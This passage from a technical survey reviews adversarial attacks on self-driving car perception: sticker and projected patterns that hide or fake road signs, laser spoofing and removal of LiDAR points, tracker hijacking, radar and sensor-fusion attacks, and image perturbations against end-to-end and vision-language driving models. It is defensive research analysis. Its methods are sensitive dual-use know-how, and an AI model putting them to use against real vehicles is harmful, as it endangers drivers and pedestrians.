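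They had full knowledge of YOLO v2 and tried to hide a sign with either a poster that covered it completely or a pair of rectangular stickers. In each test they recorded several seconds of video while moving towards the sign from 9 metres away, then ran the detector on the recording. Indoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 85.6% of frames with the poster and 85.0% with the stickers. Outdoors, the rates fell to 72.5% and 63.5%. They also tested stickers meant to make the detector see a stop sign where there was none. This attack, which they called preliminary, worked in 25% to 79% of frames in indoor videos recorded within about 3 metres.

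The team set the detection threshold at 0.1, below YOLO v2's default of 0.25. A lower threshold keeps lower-confidence detections, which made hiding objects harder and creating fake ones easier. The hiding results are therefore conservative, but the creation attacks might have been less successful at the default threshold.

Chen and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN with full knowledge of the model, using expectation over transformation to design printed stop signs that it would mislabel as a person or a sports ball. They changed only the red part of the sign and left the lettering white so that people could still read it. They photographed the signs indoors from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 12 metres away. Their boldest "person" design produced the intended label in 87% of the photographs and avoided the label "stop sign" in 93%. A fainter version achieved 13% on both measures.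 All the designs worked poorly at a 60-degree viewing angle, which the team had not simulated.

They then drove past the signs in a car park at 8 to 24 kilometres per hour, with an ordinary stop sign beside each altered one for comparison. The detector found the ordinary sign in every frame. Over 405 frames, it recognised the "person" sign as a stop sign once, reported a person in 190 frames and reported nothing in the other 214. The attack was designed to mislabel the sign, but in the moving car it hid the sign slightly more often than it mislabelled it. With a third design, intended to cause any wrong answer, the detector reported a bird in 6 frames and nothing in the other 361.

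Both studies tested short approaches or low speeds. A car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour needs about 20 metres to brake on a dry road, according to a government table cited in *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018). If an attack only begins to work at 9 metres, the car may already have seen the sign and started to slow down. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues therefore designed attacks for distances of up to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees.

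Unlike earlier methods, this hiding method disturbed the features inside the network as well as its final scores, and it optimised the pattern against realistic street scenes instead of random backgrounds. The realistic backgrounds made the larger difference, raising the average success rate against YOLO v3 from 31% to 53%. Disturbing the internal features raised it further to 60%. Detectors evidently use context to recognise a sign. Outdoors, a hiding pattern worked in 76.6% of frames on a sign without a pole, but in 53% on a sign with one.

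For creation attacks, Zhao and colleagues nested one pattern inside another, so that the whole poster worked from far away, where it occupied few pixels, and its centre worked from close up. Success still depended on distance. Hiding succeeded in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but 70% at 10 to 15 metres, because a closer sign gives the detector more detail. Creation was more reliable up close, succeeding in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day.

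| Study | Objective | Conditions | Frames in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Hiding, with a poster | Outdoors, from 9 metres | 72.5% |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Hiding, with stickers | Outdoors, from 9 metres | 63.5% |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Creation | Indoors, within 3 metres | 25–79% |
| Chen and colleagues | Mislabelling as a person | From a car at 8–24 km/h | 47% reported as a person, over 99% not reported as a stop sign |
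| Zhao and colleagues | Hiding | From a car at 30 km/h on a straight road | 72% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Creation | From a car at 30 km/h on a straight road | 76% |

These rates are out of date because they describe general-purpose detectors from 2016 to 2018. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that real vehicles probably do not use a downloaded detector that also recognises sports balls. In all three studies, the researchers recorded images or video and analysed them afterwards, so no car acted on the false output.

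The averages also don't show how the failures were spread over time. Zhao and colleagues reported the highest success rate over any 100 consecutive frames in each video, and several of their designs reached 99% outdoors. That might still not defeat a tracker that drops an object only after 60 consecutive misses, because a single detection in the middle would split the other 99 frames into runs of 49 and 50.

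White-box access is a demanding assumption, so it matters whether the patterns also fool models the attacker has not seen, and the evidence on this is mixed. Of seven other detectors tested on Chen and colleagues' untargeted sign, six recognised it as a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs, and the seventh did so in 12. Eykholt and colleagues' poster, designed for YOLO v2, hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors, but the version of Faster R-CNN they used had a default threshold of 80%, which makes an object much easier to hide. Zhao and colleagues' patterns designed on Faster R-CNN hid the sign from other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames. In the same test, their patterns designed on YOLO v3 mostly hid it in less than 20% of frames.

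### Projected and infrared light

A projector lets an attacker avoid two problems with printed patterns, which affect every passing car and stay in place for investigators to find. *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who can see a stop sign and, without touching it, projects a pattern onto it only when a chosen vehicle approaches. The attacker either knows the detector's internals or designs the pattern against another model and relies on it transferring.

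Projected light can only add to the colours already on the sign, and how much it adds depends on the surroundings. Lovisotto and colleagues first measured how projected colours looked on a real sign through a camera, then used those measurements to optimise the projection, also accounting for changes in distance, angle and brightness. They tested two detectors and two sign classifiers indoors at five light levels.

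In the dimmest setting, the attack hid the sign in over 99% of frames for every model except Mask R-CNN, which still recognised it at some shorter distances. Brighter surroundings washed out the pattern. When light rose from 120 lux, a dimly lit room, to 600 lux, the attack's success rate fell from 99.96% to 12.79% against one sign classifier and from 100% to 69.05% against the other. A sunny day is around 18,000 lux, so the results are evidence that the attack works at dusk or in the dark, but not in full daylight.

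The team also drove towards a sign at 10 to 15 kilometres per hour shortly before sunset. The attack reused patterns computed indoors, yet it succeeded in every frame against both classifiers and in over 77% of frames against both detectors. Mask R-CNN was the most resistant model in the indoor tests, but it took up to 300 milliseconds per image, compared with 22 for YOLOv3. At 30 frames per second, only YOLOv3 would finish before the next frame arrived, so a designer who chose Mask R-CNN for its better integrity would have a timing problem even without an attacker.

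Some projections need no optimisation. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) studied phantoms, flat images of ordinary things such as road signs that appear for a split second. The attacker needs no knowledge of the detector and can work remotely by inserting a sign into the video on a digital billboard. Two commercial driver-assistance systems treated phantoms as real, and one stopped the car. *bAdvertisement* (2022) applies the idea to printed advertisements. The attacker breaks into a computer network and hides a road sign in an advertisement before it goes to print, so the false sign appears on buses and billboards without anyone visiting the road.

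Phantoms also violate the integrity of the perception system as a whole, though less obviously. The planner needs a list of the signs that apply to the road, and a list that includes a picture on a billboard is wrong. Yet a detector that finds a stop sign in a picture of a stop sign has arguably done what its developers trained it to do. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) notes that phantoms exploit a model's "intended functionality rather than its vulnerabilities". The fault may therefore lie in the absence of any check on depth or context rather than in the detector's scores.

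Drivers and pedestrians can see an ordinary projection. An attacker can avoid this by using infrared light, which some cameras record but people cannot see. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) places an infrared display in front of a traffic sign, using persistence of vision to make moving lights appear as a steady image. The sign looks normal to a person, but the classifier mislabels it. As with a projector, the attacker can change the pattern or switch it on for one vehicle, but the attack depends on whether the target's camera filters out infrared light.

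### Interfering with the camera

An attacker can also corrupt the image as the camera captures it, without changing the scene. The crudest method is to shine a strong light into the lens until the picture is useless. *They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler, Lovisotto et al., 2021) presents an attack meant to be harder to notice, which exploits the rolling shutter in most inexpensive cameras. A rolling shutter records an image row by row instead of all at once, so a quickly flickering light brightens some rows and not others, leaving coloured bands across the picture. Detectors rely heavily on edges and fine texture, so thin bands can do more damage than an even glare.

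The attacker in this study can aim a laser at the camera but has no access to its video and no knowledge of the detector. Without feedback, the attacker cannot choose where the bands fall and so cannot hide a particular car or pedestrian. Köhler and colleagues reproduced the bands on seven cameras. They then added bands to recorded video from two public collections, one of driving and one of surveillance, and ran detectors on the result. With the most effective settings, the detectors missed up to 75% of the objects they had found in the original video.

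That figure is an upper estimate of what an attacker would achieve on a road, because it comes from a partly simulated test and the best settings the researchers found. Keeping a laser on the lens of a moving car would be harder than aiming at a fixed surveillance camera. The attack targets integrity, although Köhler and colleagues describe the attacker's goal as reducing a system's "reliability and performance", which sounds like a loss of availability. The camera and the detector still deliver their outputs on time, but the images are wrong and the detector's list is missing objects.

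Attackers can also put translucent stickers on the camera lens, a method that *The Outline of Deception* (2025) includes in its summary of physical attacks. A lens sticker adds the same pattern to every frame, so the attacker doesn't have to allow for the changes in size and angle that a sticker on a road sign undergoes as the car approaches. However, the pattern must work against whatever scenery the car drives through. The attacker also has to touch the vehicle, and the sticker stays on the lens, where the owner can find it.

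Sound can blur a camera's image without changing the light. Many cameras steady the picture by measuring their own movement and shifting the lens or the image to compensate. The sensor attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed include some that use sound to disturb this mechanism. The camera then corrects for movement that never happened and smears the picture, so the detector may miss an object or mistake it for another. Stickers and sound both violate the camera's integrity, and they also violate the detector's if they make its list of objects wrong.

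### Lanes and traffic lights

A lane detector does not output boxes. It outputs lines, or the path midway between them, and the car steers along that path. The attacker's aim is to bend or shift it. If *û(d)* is the reported sideways position of the lane's centre at a distance *d* ahead, and *u(d)* is the true position, an attacker who wants the car to drift right can maximise the average error over several distances:

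$$L_{\text{lane}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(\hat{u}(d_k) - u(d_k)\big)$$

Every centimetre of error in the detected lane moves the car a little, whereas an attack on a stop sign hides it only if the detector's confidence falls below a cut-off. Small lane errors add up if they last. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, leaving 0.9 metres on each side. If a false lane line turns the car one degree away from the lane's direction at 50 kilometres per hour, the car drifts sideways by about 0.24 metres per second and reaches the edge in just under four seconds.

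An attacker can create that error with false markings on the road. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, a projector casts false lane lines onto a test track for eight seconds partway through each run. The attacker does not need to alter the car's software or camera, and the lines look plausible to people nearby. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), an earlier version of the phantom study, reports that projected images caused a car to steer into the oncoming lane. Lane attacks violate integrity because they make the perception system report the wrong line.

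A traffic-light recognition system has to find the right light and then report its state, usually red, amber or green. An attacker can apply a mislabelling loss to the state alone, making a red light register as green or a green light as red. Either change violates integrity because the reported state is wrong. The attacker can also use the same objectives as for ordinary objects. One of Zhao and colleagues' creation patterns made a detector report a traffic light that did not exist, and *AdROD* considers patterns placed near a real light.

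Other parts of the system are less useful for catching errors about traffic lights than errors about cars or pedestrians. A car that vanishes between two frames is suspicious, and the tracker will keep it on the list for a while, but it is normal for a light to change from red to green between two frames. LiDAR and radar cannot confirm the change either because, as Zhao and colleagues note, they do not reveal what a sign means or what a traffic light is showing.

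### Camera attacks in 2025 and 2026

The early posters were conspicuous. Chen and colleagues admitted that a person would probably notice theirs, even if the meaning of the sign remained clear. Much recent work aims to cause the same errors with something people will ignore. *The Outline of Deception* puts its patches along the edges of traffic signs, on the grounds that other road users will eventually notice a sign with something stuck across it.

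*PHANTOM* (2025) uses anamorphic images, which are distorted so that they look right only from a particular viewpoint, one that a passing car reaches at a predictable place on the road. The attack relies on shape and perspective rather than the fine texture that Lu and colleagues' prints depended on, which was lost at a distance. It does not require access to the target model's internals. In CARLA, a driving simulator, it succeeded every time in sunny and cloudy conditions when the car was 7 to 8 metres away, and in 50% to 100% of cases in the evening and at night at 4 to 7 metres. The car travelled at 20 to 50 miles per hour, and the paper argues that the error comes too late for it to respond safely.

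The perfect score covers only the stretch from 8 metres to 7 metres. A car at 50 miles per hour crosses it in about 0.045 seconds, which is one or two frames from a 30-frame-per-second camera. A tracker that needs six frames to accept a new object would not react to an error confined to that stretch, though a system that acts on a single frame might. The simulator also omits some of the difficulties that reduced success rates in earlier outdoor tests of signs, such as imperfect printing and dirt on the lens.

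Assumptions about attackers have become more realistic in one respect and more demanding for defences in another. *AdROD*, which proposes a defence, assumes that attackers cannot edit the camera's digital images and must use visible patterns on, near or projected onto objects. In its hardest test, however, they know everything about the detector except the random numbers it generates while running. *AdROD* counts an attack as successful only if it causes errors in the list of objects, so an attack that delayed a correct list by half a second would not count.

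## Attacks on tracking, LiDAR, radar, sensor fusion and end-to-end driving models

A patch that fools a camera detector may not change how the car drives, because the tracker can compensate for missed detections and LiDAR or radar data may contradict the camera data. Researchers have therefore attacked trackers, the other sensors and the software that combines sensor data. They have also attacked the data that vehicles share and the end-to-end models that replace the whole chain of modules.

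### Hijacking a tracker

Jia and colleagues calculated how reliable a hiding attack must be to defeat a tracker that drops objects after 60 missed frames. A single detection keeps the track alive, so the attack has to succeed in over 98.3% of frames. They judged that no published attack on a detector came close, citing the 72% that Zhao and colleagues had achieved from a moving car.

The estimate was calculated rather than measured, and it depends on how the detector's misses are spread across frames. If they occurred at random, an attacker would need a success rate of about 99.8% per frame to have a 90% chance of hiding the object for all 60 frames. Real misses tend to cluster at particular distances and angles, so an attack with a lower average success rate could still cause one long run of them. Jia and colleagues also note that deployed systems usually drop objects sooner. They tested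 a tracker that drops an object after five missed frames. If misses were random, an attack that works in 90% of frames would have a 59% chance of causing five in a row.

Their own attack, tracker hijacking, needs far fewer frames. In the first frame, a patch on the back of a car makes the detector miss the car and report a box of similar shape slightly to one side. The tracker matches this false box to the car's existing track, and the Kalman filter gives the track a false sideways velocity. In later frames, the attacker only has to suppress the car's real box while the track moves away at that velocity. When the attack stops, the real box may be too far from the track for the tracker to match them.

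The attacker chooses the shift δ of the false box by solving

$$\max_{\delta} \; M(b+\delta,\, k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(b+\delta,\, k) \le \lambda, \quad \mathrm{IoU}(b+\delta,\, P) \ge \gamma$$

Here *b* is the car's real box, *k* is its track and *P* is the patch. *M* is the cost of matching a box to a track, which rises as their overlap shrinks, and λ is the highest cost the tracker accepts. The attacker wants to shift the false box as far as possible while the tracker still matches it to the same car. The false box must also overlap the patch by at least γ, because a patch most strongly affects the detector's output near it.

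Suppose the car's box is 100 pixels wide, the tracker rejects matches with an IoU below 0.3, and the false box has given the track a sideways speed of 20 pixels per frame. After three frames, the predicted box is 60 pixels away from the car and their IoU is 0.25. The tracker then treats the reappearing car as a new object and does not add it to its list for another six frames.

Jia and colleagues describe two uses of track hijacking. A patch on a parked car can make it appear to cut in front of the victim, which may cause an emergency stop. A patch on the car ahead can make that car appear to leave the lane, and the victim may then drive into it. With the 60-frame setting, the false track lasts two seconds after the attack, but the real car is missing for only 0.2 seconds. A vehicle at 50 kilometres per hour covers less than 3 metres in that time, so a single hijacking seems more likely to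 cause needless braking than a collision with the car ahead. A tracker that drops objects sooner is easier to defeat with a hiding attack, but it also discards a hijacked track sooner.

The team tested the attack on 20 video clips picked by hand from 100 random ones. They counted an attack as successful if the tracker could not match the target's box to any existing track after the attack stopped. Hijacking took two to three consecutive frames on average. With three frames it succeeded almost every time, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only hid the car. With one frame it succeeded 30% or 50% of the time, depending on how much measurement noise the Kalman filter was set to expect. These rates assume that the patch fools the detector in every attacked frame. The team edited the video digitally and left printed patches for future work, so they did not test how a car would react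 to a hijacked track.

In 2022, Muller and colleagues extended hijacking to physical attacks with AttrackZone. It targets Siamese trackers, which follow one object by comparing a stored image of it with each new frame and producing a heatmap of where the object probably is. According to *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025), AttrackZone exploits how these trackers generate the heatmap to take control of the object's bounding box. Siamese trackers don't have to link a whole list of detections, so the result does not show that Jia and colleagues' method would work equally well from a printed patch.

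*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks* describes an attack on the tracker that does not interfere with the detector. The attacker moves objects along a planned path so that the tracker gives one object's identity to another. Every detection box can be correct while the tracks are wrong, in which case only the tracker's integrity has failed. The paper says that defences protecting the detector can also stop earlier attacks on tracking, but here they would have nothing to correct.

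### Adding points to a LiDAR scan

A LiDAR calculates the distance *r* to a surface from the time Δ*t* that a laser pulse takes to return:

$$r = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light. A change of 67 nanoseconds in the return time moves a point by 10 metres. An attacker who sends infrared pulses to the sensor at the right moments can therefore make it record points where there is no surface. Researchers call this LiDAR spoofing.

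The earliest attack, in 2015, relayed the LiDAR's own pulses back to it. It could not create an object closer than the attacker's device (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023, *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*). Later attackers overcame this by synchronising their pulses with the LiDAR's scan. They could place about 10 fake points in 2017, 60 in 2019 and 200 in 2020.

Adding false LiDAR points does not always create a false object. Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, first added points to the input of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, without considering how its detector worked. None of the several patterns they tried created an obstacle. They could inject far fewer points, across a much narrower angle, than a real vehicle about 7 metres away returned.

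They then treated the placement of the points as an adversarial-example problem, with full knowledge of the detector. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) reports that they claimed a 75% success rate. The false obstacle appeared 2 to 8 metres in front of the car, according to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021).

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun et al., 2020) describes an attack that no longer requires knowledge of the detector's internals. Detectors have to recognise a car partly hidden behind another, even though it reflects few points. An attacker can imitate this sparse pattern directly in front of the victim, where a real car would return far more points. The attack uses at most 200 points and aims to make the detector report a vehicle 5 to 8 metres ahead, close enough to make a fast-moving car brake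 hard.

### Hiding objects from LiDAR

An attacker can hide an object from LiDAR perception by changing the object's shape, without using a laser. Tu and colleagues (2020) designed an object to sit on a car's roof. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* reports that it hid the whole car from LiDAR perception with an 80% success rate. The LiDAR still measures the surfaces of the car and the object correctly, but the detector does not recognise the combined shape as a car, so the attack violates the detector's integrity and not the sensor's.

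Other attacks remove the real points. *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) describes an attack that moves points on a real object outside the box the detector would have drawn around it. The paper assumes an attacker can alter up to 200 points within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees.

Cao and colleagues went further in *You Can't See Me* (2022; USENIX Security 2023) by removing genuine points from the LiDAR's output. LiDARs ignore echoes from closer than a minimum distance. The attacker forges echoes within that distance, which displace the genuine ones, and the sensor then discards the forgeries. The real surface produces no points, so later software has no displaced points to find. According to Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, synchronised removal could delete about 4,000 points before they improved the technique.

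### Newer LiDAR units and tests at driving speed

Nearly all of this work used one first-generation sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested nine LiDARs, including newer units with two features that make spoofing harder. Timing randomisation varies when the laser fires, so an attacker cannot predict when a forged pulse has to arrive. Pulse fingerprinting marks the outgoing pulses so that the LiDAR can reject pulses without the mark. Manufacturers added these features mainly to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with one another.

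An improved device injected over 6,000 points into the VLP-16's scan, enough to draw a recognisable car or person, so an attacker no longer has to exploit a weakness in the detector to create an object close to the car. But the VLP-16 was the only one of the nine sensors tested on which the team could inject a chosen pattern. The attacks by Cao and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues both rely on that ability, so their success rates cannot be carried over to newer sensors.

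The change affected removal attacks less. The team introduced high-frequency removal, which floods the LiDAR with pulses and needs no synchronisation. It removed over 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, which they say is enough for five cars. To hide an object, the attack only has to remove its real points, so it doesn't matter much where the false ones land. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) calls the method jamming because it leaves the point cloud close to random noise. If the LiDAR still delivers each scan on time, the attack violates its integrity, not its availability.

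Those tests took place within 10 metres of a stationary sensor, and earlier experiments with moving targets had not exceeded 5 kilometres per hour. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) carried out roadside attacks on a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres per hour, starting when it was 110 metres away. High-frequency removal succeeded at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres away, which they give as its braking distance. At that speed, the vehicle takes 5.4 seconds to go from 110 metres to 20, longer than the two-second memory of the tracker that Jia and colleagues studied.

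The original method worked poorly on LiDARs with pulse fingerprinting. A modified version, which uses some knowledge of when the LiDAR scans, removed at least 96% of the points within its angle of attack on all three commercial LiDARs tested. It succeeded every time against the moving vehicle until the distance fell to 40 metres. If a hidden obstacle reappeared at that distance, the car would still have twice its braking distance to respond.

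The team also attacked a vehicle driven by the open-source system Autoware.ai. The vehicle failed to detect an obstacle the size of an SUV and hit a mock car. This removal test was closed-loop, but Sato, Suzuki and colleagues ran it at 5 kilometres per hour to avoid damaging the facilities, and they used a first-generation LiDAR, the VLP-32c. The high-speed result came from a different experiment. Together, the two results make a collision at road speed plausible, but neither experiment produced one. The threat model also assumes a straight, flat road and a LiDAR at a known height.

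### Radar

Automotive radar measures distance with a signal called a chirp, whose frequency rises steadily. The receiver mixes the outgoing chirp with its echo. Because the echo left earlier, its frequency is lower, and the difference between them is proportional to the distance *R*:

$$f_{\text{beat}} = \frac{2SR}{c}$$

where *S* is the rate at which the chirp's frequency rises. The radar obtains an object's speed from how the signal changes over successive chirps. An attacker who transmits an imitation echo with a different delay creates a false distance, and one who also imitates the changes between chirps can create a false speed.

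Khan and colleagues list radio manipulation of raw radar data among the attacks that can make a vehicle misdetect obstacles. They found that researchers have paid more attention to radar in recent years. A false speed could be particularly useful to an attacker. Jia and colleagues had to create one indirectly, through a false position, but radar reports speed in each measurement, so an attacker could falsify it directly. Whether the false speed affects the car depends on how much weight the fusion software gives to radar.

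### Whether several sensors protect one another

A vehicle with several types of sensors should be able to detect when an attacker has fooled one of them, because an infrared pulse aimed at a LiDAR does not add a car to the camera image, and a printed sticker does not change a radar echo. How well this protects the vehicle depends on how its software handles conflicting sensor data.

Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of fooling the camera and, independently, a 50% chance of fooling the LiDAR. The fusion software could report an object if either sensor finds it, or only if both do.

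| Fusion rule | Chance of hiding a real object | Chance of creating a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Report an object if either sensor finds it | 30% (both sensors must fail) | 80% (one failure is enough) |
| Report an object only if both sensors find it | 80% (one failure is enough) | 30% (both sensors must fail) |

Neither rule protects against both attacks, and the attack a designer leaves open becomes easier than it would be against either sensor alone. Real fusion software can weight the sensors by reliability, which reduces the trade-off but gives an attacker a reason to target the sensor with the most weight. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces the steps from LiDAR spoofing to a collision. If LiDAR dominates the fusion, an object that disappears from the LiDAR's output also disappears from the fused output. To cause a crash, the attacker must also sustain the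 effect at close range.

The calculation above applies only when failures are independent, but some attacks are designed to make several sensors fail together. Cao and colleagues (2021) shaped a solid object to evade both camera and LiDAR detection. An object's shape determines both how it looks in an image and where it reflects laser pulses, so one design can be optimised against both detectors. Khan and colleagues describe later work by Zhu and colleagues in which objects interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time.

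Adding more sensors of the same type does not solve this problem either. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) assumes that a spoofing device can compromise only one LiDAR, but that an object shaped to deceive LiDAR may fool several. A second LiDAR can therefore expose forged pulses but make the same mistake as the first about such an object.

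The frustum attack, by Hallyburton and colleagues (2022), forges LiDAR points that are consistent with the image from an uncompromised camera. A camera measures direction well but not distance, so a box in its image corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region of space that widens with distance. The part of this pyramid between two distances is a frustum. If the attacker places a false car inside a real car's frustum, both cars project onto roughly the same part of the image. Late-fusion software that compares LiDAR and camera boxes may then treat the camera's detection of the real car as confirmation of the false one.

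An attacker can change the reported distance considerably, but only while the false car's projected box still matches the real car's box. Suppose the real car is 30 metres ahead and a false car of the same size is 24 metres ahead in the same direction. The false car's projected box is 1.25 times as wide and as tall as the real car's. If the two boxes share a centre, their IoU is 1/1.25², or 0.64, which would pass a threshold of 0.5. At 15 metres, the IoU would be 0.25 and the software would reject the match. Newer LiDARs restrict the frustum attack further, because it also requires injecting chosen patterns, which Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues could do only with the VLP-16.

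Khan and colleagues simulated an attack that combines an infrared laser with LiDAR spoofing to feed false evidence to both sensors. It produced high-confidence phantom objects that single-sensor defences would miss. They present this digital simulation as a proof of concept, and it is weaker evidence than the roadside tests of LiDAR removal. They also reviewed 48 studies of perception attacks from 2019 to 2025 and found that only a few examined sensor fusion. Using several sensors makes it harder to fool a car by attacking only one, but there is much less evidence about attackers who anticipate that the car will compare its sensors.

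### Fabricated data in cooperative perception

Cooperative perception extends fusion across vehicles, so a car can use data from others nearby to detect a pedestrian hidden from its own LiDAR. Vehicles may share raw point clouds (early fusion), feature maps from inside a detector (intermediate fusion) or finished lists of objects (late fusion). An attacker who controls one participating vehicle can send false data without aiming a laser at another car's LiDAR. Encryption and signatures do not prevent this, because the attacker alters the data before the vehicle signs it.

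Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, write the victim's output for one frame as

$$y' = g\big(f(V),\; f(A)+\delta,\; f(X_1), \ldots, f(X_N)\big)$$

*V*, *A* and the *X* terms are the LiDAR scans from the victim, the attacker and the honest vehicles. *f* processes the data before vehicles share it, and *g* performs fusion and detection afterwards. The attacker controls only δ, the change to their own contribution.

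Choosing δ is difficult in practice because the attacker must send it before the victim combines the data, when the other vehicles' scans for that frame may not have arrived. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated δ from the previous frame and moved it to where the target would be in the next. Their attack on feature maps took 89 milliseconds on average, less than the 100 milliseconds between LiDAR scans.

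They tested creation and removal attacks in 300 simulated scenarios each. Every scenario had three to five cooperating vehicles and a target within 30 metres of the victim.

| What the vehicles share | Creation succeeded | Removal succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Point clouds | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Lists of objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The measured results in the last row show the trade-off between fusion rules. The victim accepts an object if any vehicle reports it, so a single dishonest vehicle can almost always add a false car but can rarely remove a real one, because another vehicle usually reports it. When vehicles share richer data, they lose this protection against removal. The attacker cannot delete the points that honest vehicles send, but it can add points that stop the detector from recognising the object. Simply replacing the object's points with ground in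 the attacker's own scan worked only 5% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues used a generous test for creation attacks, counting one as a success if the detector placed a box that overlapped the target area at all. On shared point clouds, the average IoU between the best box and the intended one was 0.55. Attacks on point clouds worked better when the attacker was close to the target and the honest vehicles were further away. When the team dropped 10% of the messages, success rates fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, partly because some of the attacker's own messages were lost.

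They then recorded data from three real vehicles on a test site and used it to emulate driving scenarios with Apollo. In one, the victim was turning right when a false vehicle appeared to cross its path. The attack on point clouds created this vehicle in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to give way. In another, the attacker hid an approaching car while the victim merged into traffic. The car reappeared in the last 5 of 50 frames, too late for Apollo to avoid a collision in the emulation. These emulations include the planner's reaction, but they replay recorded scenes.

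Like other phantom obstacles, the false vehicle in the right turn violates integrity and keeps the car from moving, though the paper calls it a denial-of-service attack. An earlier attack by Tu and colleagues on shared feature maps is closer to the boundary between integrity and availability. In Zhang and colleagues' reproduction, it added an average of 56.2 false boxes per frame and reduced the detector's average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, to nearly 1%. That makes the list of detected objects useless, but the attack violates availability only if the extra boxes also make a component miss its deadline.

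### End-to-end and vision-language driving models

An end-to-end model may have no list of objects to falsify, so researchers measure an attack by how far it changes the model's planned path. If *M* is the model, *x* is an original image and *x′* is its altered version, the average shift over *N* images and *T* future time steps is

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert M(x_i)_t - M(x'_i)_t \big\rVert_2$$

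The measure compares the model's output with its own earlier output, not with a correct one. A 3-metre shift towards a wall is dangerous, but the same shift along an empty lane may only mean that the car drives a little slower.

An open-loop test cannot show how errors build up, because it feeds the model recorded images and a wrong steering command has no effect on the next image. *AD²* (2026) argues that such tests are insufficient and compares the closed-loop performance of end-to-end models with and without an attack. However, not every closed-loop experiment tests perception. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) ran the models UniAD and VAD in a closed loop and found a notable decline in performance when nearby vehicles drove in a hostile way. Those vehicles were part of the simulated scene, so the models' input was not falsified.

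Vision-language models are another target because they interpret the scene partly through language. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier attacks on them. The 2024 attack uses full knowledge of the model to find image changes that keep working when the wording of the instruction varies. The 2025 attack uses substitute models to insert misleading meaning into the image and disrupt the target model's reasoning about the scene.

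Zeng and colleagues' own attack, adversarial flow matching, uses a generative model to redraw the camera image with changes that people are unlikely to notice. They tested it on two driving models, SimLingo and TransFuser. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, which passes image features to a language model that helps produce the driving actions. TransFuser combines camera and LiDAR features and has no language model. Both contain Transformers, networks that relate every part of the input to every other part. The attack aims to distort the features that the Transformer extracts, especially around the road.

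In open-loop tests, the team counted an attack as successful if the predicted path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane. The attack succeeded against SimLingo on 87.1% of daytime images and 86.0% of night-time images, and against TransFuser on 88.2% of ordinary scenes and 69.4% of complex ones. Projected gradient descent succeeded more often against SimLingo, on 95.5% of daytime images, but its changes were easier to see.

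The closed-loop test used SimLingo on ten routes from Bench2Drive, a benchmark for the CARLA simulator. The team altered one frame in ten. They compared their attack with the two gradient methods, DiffAttack (which also uses a generative model), and two methods that alter colours, PerC-AL and NCF.

| Attack on SimLingo | Open-loop success, daytime | Route completed | Off-road rate | Average collisions | Routes on which the car got stuck |
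|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 79.5% | 42.3% | 15.0% | 2.7 | 70% |
| Projected gradient descent | 95.5% | 23.1% | 16.3% | 2.4 | 70% |
| DiffAttack | 60.0% | 5.1% | 18.6% | 0.6 | 70% |
| PerC-AL | 71.4% | 10.6% | 26.1% | 1.4 | 50% |
| NCF | 32.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Adversarial flow matching | 87.1% | 17.3% | 40.1% | 1.5 | 60% |

The open-loop scores predict the closed-loop ones poorly. NCF looked weakest on recorded images, but in the closed-loop test it kept the car from moving at all. Zeng and colleagues regard this as a low-severity failure and stress that their own attack forced the car off the road most often. But the fast gradient sign method caused more collisions, so which attack is most dangerous depends on the measure. With ten routes, each one accounts for ten percentage points in the last column, so small differences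 there mean little.

The team classes its attack as grey-box, but it needs gradients from the Transformer that processes the images, which an outsider would not normally have. When tested on the other model, images made for TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo 46.7% of the time, while images made for SimLingo succeeded against TransFuser only 12.8% of the time. The 12.8% rate in particular does not support the team's conclusion that an attacker only needs to know that a model contains a Transformer.

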